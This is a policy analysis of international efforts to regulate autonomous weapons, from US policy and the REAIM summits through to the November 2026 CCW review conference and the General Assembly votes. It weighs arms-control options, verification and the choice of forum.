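The directive is more demanding than this suggests, because it also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. But Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the landmine comparison and later ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The treaty's supporters want some weapons banned whatever officials decide. Some governments mix the two vocabularies. British doctrine, for example, calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

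The American standard may also change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review the policy every year. The deadline passed in September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon memo in January had apparently already removed the requirement for human judgment. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would protect soldiers and allies if the rewrite shortened testing or weakened commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

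The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the committee's draft would require ways for operators to intervene, records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Hegseth is also moving quickly. He announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should reach initial operational capability by October 2027. The American standard could soon have more legal force than ever, or much less, so a foreign government would be unwise to plan around either outcome.

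### The REAIM summits

The Hague summit also began a wider series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which brings together governments, companies and researchers. Each summit has produced a non-binding document. The totals below come from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
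| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 40 by late February | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit had signed the declaration by its close, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI* (2026). Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign anything (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). The declaration also proposed more concrete principles than its predecessor, and Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said in The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* that this made some countries uncomfortable.

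These causes are hard to separate because Washington pulled back just as the text became more specific. If the content did put states off, voluntary norms have the same problem as treaties, in that governments sign readily only when the text commits them to little. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* raises the question of whether middle powers will continue the work if the great powers lose interest. Middle powers could agree on good practice among themselves, but they could not stop American and Chinese drones from misreading each other.

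### Which limits do rivals keep?

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a 2022 paper for the Center for a New American Security, that limits on a weapon are more likely to last if its military value is low relative to its horror, the line between permitted and forbidden conduct is clear, and states can check whether others comply.

Anti-personnel mines do fairly well on all of these. By the 1990s they had become less valuable to major armies, and the injuries they caused were plain to see. "Never use them" is a simple rule. Members can invite outsiders to watch them destroy their stockpiles, and people tend to find out about newly laid minefields, if only because the mines kill or injure someone.

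A drone that searches for armoured vehicles and attacks whatever it finds is a poor candidate for a ban. It has high military value and causes no distinctive injury. The line between permitted and forbidden versions is blurred because armies already let software steer, avoid obstacles and track a target, and nobody has agreed on how much more it should be allowed to do. A rival would struggle to check compliance, since the two versions may differ only in their code.

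Narrower limits do better on the tests. A ban on machines that target people draws a clearer line than a requirement for "meaningful" human control. A ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon does better still, because few governments see much value in handing over that decision and an error would obviously have terrible consequences. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Senate committee's draft would make this American law. Neither country can easily verify the other's promise, but each would gain little by breaking its own and would put itself in danger.

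These tests explain past successes better than they predict new ones. Observers tend not to agree that a weapon had little military value until armies have given it up, as happened with mines.

### Rules for encounters between machines

Rivals can also reduce the danger without limiting any weapons. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Before the 1972 agreement, American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range and had collided several times. Without giving up any ships, the two governments agreed to keep them clear of one another, signal their manoeuvres and refrain from simulating attacks. Their naval officers met regularly to go over complaints.

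A version for autonomous vehicles could say how an uncrewed boat should behave near a foreign warship and how it should signal that no one is steering. Governments could also agree to keep such vehicles out of certain waters, or set up a channel for explaining that a machine had malfunctioned. Because these rules would concern conduct that both sides can observe, governments would not need to define an autonomous weapon in every detail.

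The analogy is imperfect because a Soviet captain could answer a radio call and explain a strange manoeuvre, whereas a machine can give only the answers its designers anticipated. A government might also blame a deliberate attack on faulty software. The rules would still be worth having because they would require so little of either side. The American and Chinese presidents held a summit on AI in September 2026, and SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026) makes recommendations for the follow-up dialogue. That dialogue looks more promising than REAIM as a place to agree such rules, since only the two rivals have to consent.

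### How two autonomous forces could start a war

Altmann and Sauer doubt that rules of conduct are enough. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), they imagine two swarms of armed drones facing each other at short range during a crisis. Each side has programmed its swarm to return fire immediately, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can respond. One swarm's sensors mistake a flash of sunlight for a rocket launch and it fires, so the other swarm responds to a real attack. By the time an officer on either side understands this, both swarms are fighting and commanders further away are getting reports of an enemy offensive.

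This can happen even if no commander is reckless. *Stepping back from the brink* quotes Altmann, who wrote as early as 2004 that such weapons would create "strong pressures for fast attack if both opponents have got them". Each side speeds up its reactions because it fears the other's, and a person who takes a minute to decide becomes a liability. Sauer compares the danger to stock markets, where trading algorithms have interacted in costly ways that nobody foresaw. Rival armies cannot test their systems together in advance, since neither will show the other its software. The danger grows if one side thinks small, stealthy drones threaten its nuclear forces.

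A hotline is too slow to stop fighting between the swarms, though it might keep the war from spreading. For this reason, Altmann and Sauer want binding limits that keep people involved in the decision to attack. Either side would put itself at risk by slowing down alone, but both would be safer if they slowed down together. This is a classic argument for arms control, and it does not depend on harm to civilians or on the dignity of the soldiers killed.

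No two such swarms have yet fought each other, so the argument rests on analogy. Armies also have a selfish reason for caution, because they may destroy their own equipment if they shoot too quickly. Still, Robert Work, then the American deputy defense secretary, said in 2016 that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines". If each side worries about this, self-restraint may not last long without some assurance that the other is also holding back.

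### Checking what the software does

Such assurance is hard to provide. Cold War treaties counted missiles, and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe counted tanks and other equipment. Sauer explains that counting does not work for autonomy because nobody can see it from the outside. An inspector might read the code, but few armies would allow that, and those that did could install a different version the next day.

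Mark Gubrud and Altmann suggested in 2013 that inspectors check attacks instead of weapons. Each weapon would store a tamper-proof record of what the operator saw, what they ordered and when. The army would keep the record secret but send an international body a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. After a suspicious attack, the body could ask to see the full record and compare it with the fingerprint.

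This would make it hard to invent a human decision afterwards. It would not reveal an attack that the army never registered, and investigators would need some way to link a wrecked drone to a particular record. It also would not show whether the operator had thought about the target or just pressed the button. The Senate draft's requirement for records of target selection suggests that American legislators think part of this is feasible, but they would keep the records within the United States. Getting a government at war to show its records to anyone else would be politically difficult.

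### Who the voluntary norms leave out

Campaigners reply that voluntary norms bind nobody. The American declaration supports their argument, since its process ended when a new president lost interest. Treaties can fail too, but the states that left the Mine Ban Treaty had to give notice and explain themselves, while a government can stop following a voluntary norm without telling anyone.

Campaigners also object that rules between rivals protect mainly those rivals. An agreement that prevents an accidental battle in the Pacific does nothing for a village where a militia uses autonomous drones, or where a great power is fighting a much weaker enemy that cannot threaten to retaliate in kind. Reciprocity gives little protection to civilians in such wars, and Sauer expects the technology to spread easily because so much of the hardware and software is commercial. A treaty would at least give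 these civilians a rule to appeal to, although it would not stop a militia that ignores the law.

### Ukraine and Gaza

Ukraine and Russia have heavily jammed each other's drones, so engineers developed software that completes an attack after the radio link fails. The pilot locks onto a target on the screen, and the drone steers itself over the last few hundred metres. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

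Because a person selects the target, these drones are not fully autonomous, and the ICRC's treaty would not prohibit them as autonomous weapons. But if the software can follow a tank, engineers can also train it to look for tanks. The war has therefore made autonomy look more valuable. By Scharre and Lamberth's tests, that makes any limit less likely to last. The two armies have not agreed on any reciprocal restraint, but Ukraine signed the 2026 REAIM document. This suggests that a country fighting for its survival can accept voluntary norms, perhaps because it gives up little by doing so.

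The controversy in Gaza was over software that proposed targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to these sources, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

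On either account a person approved each attack, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon and a treaty limited to such weapons would not cover it. The American declaration would, because Steene and Jenks include software that supports decisions, and its measure on automation bias describes this danger. The declaration therefore has a wider scope than such a treaty, but it has no legal force. Sauer's idea of meaningful control, which excludes "mindless pushing of a button", would also rule out a 20-second check, but only if negotiators applied it beyond autonomous weapons. CSIS now argues for treating the software that finds and selects targets as part of the weapon system, which would close some of the gap in coverage.

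### Can companies hold the line?

Companies could in theory set limits that governments will not. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

The AI company Anthropic had a harsher dispute in 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, it ruled out fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate it a "supply chain risk", then quickly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which agreed to "any lawful use" of its products. The June memorandum went further and directed the Pentagon and other agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A company can still refuse,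 but it may lose the government as a customer, and the government can buy from another supplier. Company limits also have the same weakness as voluntary norms between states, because each firm worries that a less scrupulous rival will take its place.

Companies also influence governments. In SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun warn that governments which consult companies on military AI may give them undue influence over the rules. Firms have taken part in REAIM from the beginning, and the General Assembly asked for their views in 2024. States insist that the decisions remain theirs, but Blanchard and Bruun argue that formal control does not guarantee independent judgement if officials know less about the technology than the firms do. Contract terms like those of 2026 could make this worse, because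 governments that drop suppliers for refusing certain uses would be left taking advice mostly from companies that accept any use.

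## The choice of forum: consensus in Geneva or a vote in New York

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the CCW's parties had to decide what to do next. They met in Geneva for a review conference from 16 to 21 November. Most of them wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but the United States and Russia did not, and under the consensus rule either could block it.

### From the September report to a draft mandate

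The conference could build on the expert group's September report, which contains the definition and lists steps that states should take to comply with humanitarian law. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), an account of the conference documents by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises these steps. Armies should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of use, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. They should guard against biased data and automation bias, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

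Much of this resembles the restrictions in the ICRC's proposed treaty, but the prohibitions are missing. The ICRC told the conference that the group had failed to agree on any, and that a ban on unpredictable weapons was no longer in the text despite broad support.

Support for negotiating had grown quickly in the meantime. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, found 46 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft at the end of 2025 and 76 by 4 September 2026. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW. These 70 had endorsed slightly stronger versions than the one the group adopted, because American and Russian delegates cut the text back at the last session.

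*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. Løvold's reports appear in the newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand were also among the six sponsors of a 2006 request for CCW negotiations on cluster munitions, reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*. That request failed, and Norway took the issue to Oslo.

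The conference worked mainly from a milder draft. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested fifteen days of negotiation in 2027 and another fifteen in 2028, ending with a draft protocol (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The conference almost stalled before it reached autonomous weapons. The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, and wanted any party to be able to stop all of them from speaking by complaining that one had been political. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that two smaller CCW meetings the week before ended without an agenda because of these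 demands, which the United States also criticised. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that similar Russian objections forced the parties' 2024 annual meeting into informal session. In November 2026 the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

Delegates argued over the mandate behind closed doors, as Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By Thursday evening they had put the key words of Schialer's draft in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", and the alternative to "protocol" was "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon a new version proposed a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols.

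During the night the treaty's supporters gave up the protocol in stages. After the "framework protocol" had become a plain "protocol", they accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol". Then they gave up the presumption. At about two in the morning the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone from the text.

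The change of verb probably mattered least. The UN cybercrime convention of 2024, which began as a Russian initiative, came from a committee told to "elaborate" a convention. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty. Without the word "protocol", delegates can spend two years on a text and still disagree about whether it binds anyone. And without "prohibitions and restrictions", the mandate no longer commits them to forbidding anything.

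### Two more years

According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the conference's final document, the expert group must produce an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its legal nature, and report in 2028. The wording does not include "negotiate". The group will meet for ten days a year, and its 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September.

Løvold slightly overstates the problem in describing the instrument as having "no clear content". The group has to examine how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, what would help states implement that law, and whether they need to codify and develop it. The group also has to recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol.

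Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The change in the group's mandate gives her view some support. In 2023 the parties asked the group only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", which the Dutch ambassador called "a carefully crafted formula" in the Government of the Netherlands' briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Now the group must write the instrument itself. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a diplomat as saying that a protocol "at least" remained possible.

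Campaigners saw the outcome as a defeat. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on AI risks, called it "an empty agreement" in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) and urged states to take the issue to another assembly. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that states should reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol. None did, although the consensus rule gave Austria and Brazil the same veto as Russia. Presumably they preferred a weak mandate to none, since the old one was about to expire.

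The campaigners are probably right about 2028. The group must agree its recommendation by consensus, so it could include the word "binding" only with the consent of governments that would not accept the word "negotiate". But even if they refuse, a finished text would be useful because its supporters could take it to another forum.

### What the powers wanted

| State | What it wanted | Why |
|---|---|---|
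| United States | Five years of work towards a non-binding text | Easier to revise, and needs no ratification |
| Russia | Further discussion, with voluntary guidelines at most | Considers existing law sufficient |
| India | Work to stay in the CCW, with no binding treaty for now | The main military powers take part there |
| China | A ban on use but not development, with a narrow definition | Limits the worst weapons while leaving research free |
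| Britain, France, Germany | Talks on a text without first settling its legal status | Keeps the sceptical powers involved |
| Netherlands | A text that no party would block | Chaired the expert group and needed consensus |

The United States set out the most detailed position. In a working paper of 4 November, it proposed a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. It argued that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

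The American plan would mainly explain how each army should apply the law that already binds it. It improves on the 2023 declaration in one respect, because Russia and China would have to agree to the text. But it falls short of arms control, since it would not limit what rivals may build or deploy, or give them a new way to check on each other. Russia offered even less. Its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, and they did not propose another way to manage the danger that two autonomous forces might start a war by accident.

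India chaired the CCW's expert group in 2017 and 2018 and has a stake in that forum. In 2023 it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, objecting that a second track would duplicate the CCW's work. The objection was about where to hold talks, and India did not propose reciprocal limits alongside it.

China is the only sceptic in the table that has proposed a limit, but its 2018 working paper for the expert group defined the weapons so narrowly that armies would give up little. The limit would cover only lethal weapons that operate without a human throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn by themselves in ways that exceed their users' expectations, and few armies would want such weapons. A ban on use alone would also let each side keep stockpiles ready in case the other broke its word.

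France and Germany are harder to classify. Unlike Britain, both co-sponsored a working paper that described the group's draft as a sufficient basis for negotiating "an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The paper did not call for a binding instrument, so France and Germany could support negotiations without committing themselves to a treaty.

### Four votes in the General Assembly

Russia could not stop the General Assembly from taking up the subject. The first three rows below are votes of the full Assembly, and the last is the First Committee's vote on 29 October 2026.

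| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Vote totals have barely changed since 2024, but governments have voted to go further each time. In 2023 they asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, which led to a July 2024 report that the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA, 2025) reprints in a study guide. In 2024 they set up informal consultations in New York, which let states outside the CCW join. The 2025 resolution referred to "future negotiations", and the 2026 text called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument".

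The United States had voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, before the change of administration. India has not voted against since 2023. China abstained in October 2026, so the five opponents did not include every major developer of autonomous weapons.

Such a resolution shows which states are isolated and can start work that no single state can block. The Assembly can also call a negotiating conference, set its voting rules, or adopt a finished treaty and open it for signature. But it cannot make a state join a treaty or direct the CCW, which its own parties control. So far the Assembly has only urged the CCW to act. In October, 163 states voted to do so and five voted against. Three weeks later, two of those five got most of what they wanted in Geneva.

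### Ways out of the CCW

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, shows how states can get around a veto. A UN conference could adopt it only by consensus, and in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. It came into force in December 2014.

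The arms trade negotiations differed in two important ways. The negotiators already had a complete treaty when the three states blocked it, whereas the expert group has a list of elements with no prohibitions. The states that blocked the treaty in 2013 were also not the main arms exporters. The United States, the largest exporter, voted for it, although it never ratified it. Now the objectors are the United States and Russia, which are among the leading developers of autonomous weapons.

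The UN General Assembly could instead start the negotiations itself, as it did for the ban on nuclear weapons. It voted in 2016 to call a conference, which adopted a treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, and none has joined the treaty. This route also appeals to campaigners because an Assembly mandate on autonomous weapons could cover policing and border control as well as war.

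Governments could also write the rules outside the UN with whichever states support them, as they did for landmines in Ottawa. Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others on the eve of the conference to prepare a "parallel process" of this sort. The seven sponsors of the October proposal are obvious candidates to host it, but they asked for negotiations inside the CCW and have not yet offered to hold them anywhere else.

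The parties might also vote inside the CCW, as Rosert and Sauer recommended, since they decide by consensus there only by custom. But Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, writes that consensus has turned from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible". A president who called a vote would need most delegations to defend the decision, and some supporters of a treaty might hesitate. Pakistan, for instance, backs one but may not want to weaken a rule that protects it in other disarmament talks.

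### What 98 supporters could do under each rule

Suppose a CCW president does call a vote on a binding protocol. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting or open to one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The earlier count of 70 parties measured readiness to negotiate from the group's draft instead. If every state in each count voted yes, the results would be as follows.

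| Rule | Needed | With 98 | With 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection from any party | Fails | Fails |
| Majority of all 128 parties | 65 | Passes | Passes |
| Two-thirds of all 128 parties | 86 | Passes if at least 86 are parties | Fails by 16 |
| Two-thirds of votes cast, ignoring abstentions | Twice as many for as against | Passes if at least 86 are parties | Passes if no more than 35 vote against |
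| Two-thirds of a conference of supporters, as in Ottawa | 66 of 98, or 47 of 70 | Passes | Passes |

Under consensus, a proposal passes if no state objects, however many support it. One with 70 states in favour and 58 silent would pass, but Russia alone could block one that the other 127 supported.

The 98 states may not all be parties to the CCW. The campaign calls them only "states" in its headline, and states outside the convention can attend its conferences as observers. In the September count, 6 of the 76 supporters were not parties. If the same share applied here, about 8 of the 98 would not be parties, leaving 90 votes, just enough for two-thirds of the membership. If 13 were not parties, the motion would fall short. Some of the states that were merely open to a protocol might also abstain or vote no once they saw the text, and losing five of them would reduce the 90 votes to 85,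 which is too few. The campaigners' simple majority is therefore secure, but they could easily miss two-thirds.

Two-thirds of the General Assembly's 193 members is 129. Automated Decision Research lists 130 states that have at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument. If all of them voted for a treaty, they could adopt it even if every other member voted against. In practice some members would abstain or miss the vote, so the treaty could still pass if a few supporters dropped out.

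But none of these votes would get the states that build the weapons to consent. Even the blinding laser protocol, which no state blocked, had only 111 of the CCW's 128 parties by May 2026. The Arms Trade Treaty gives supporters of a vote some hope, because China abstained in 2013 and joined in 2020, but Russia and India also abstained and are still outside.

Japan has argued for staying in Geneva. It told the UN in 2024 that it wanted "effective rules" agreed by consensus with the states that have advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 points out that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan but leave those neighbours' weapons unregulated. That is a good reason to want those states in the treaty, but twelve years of consensus talks have not brought them any closer to accepting a binding limit.
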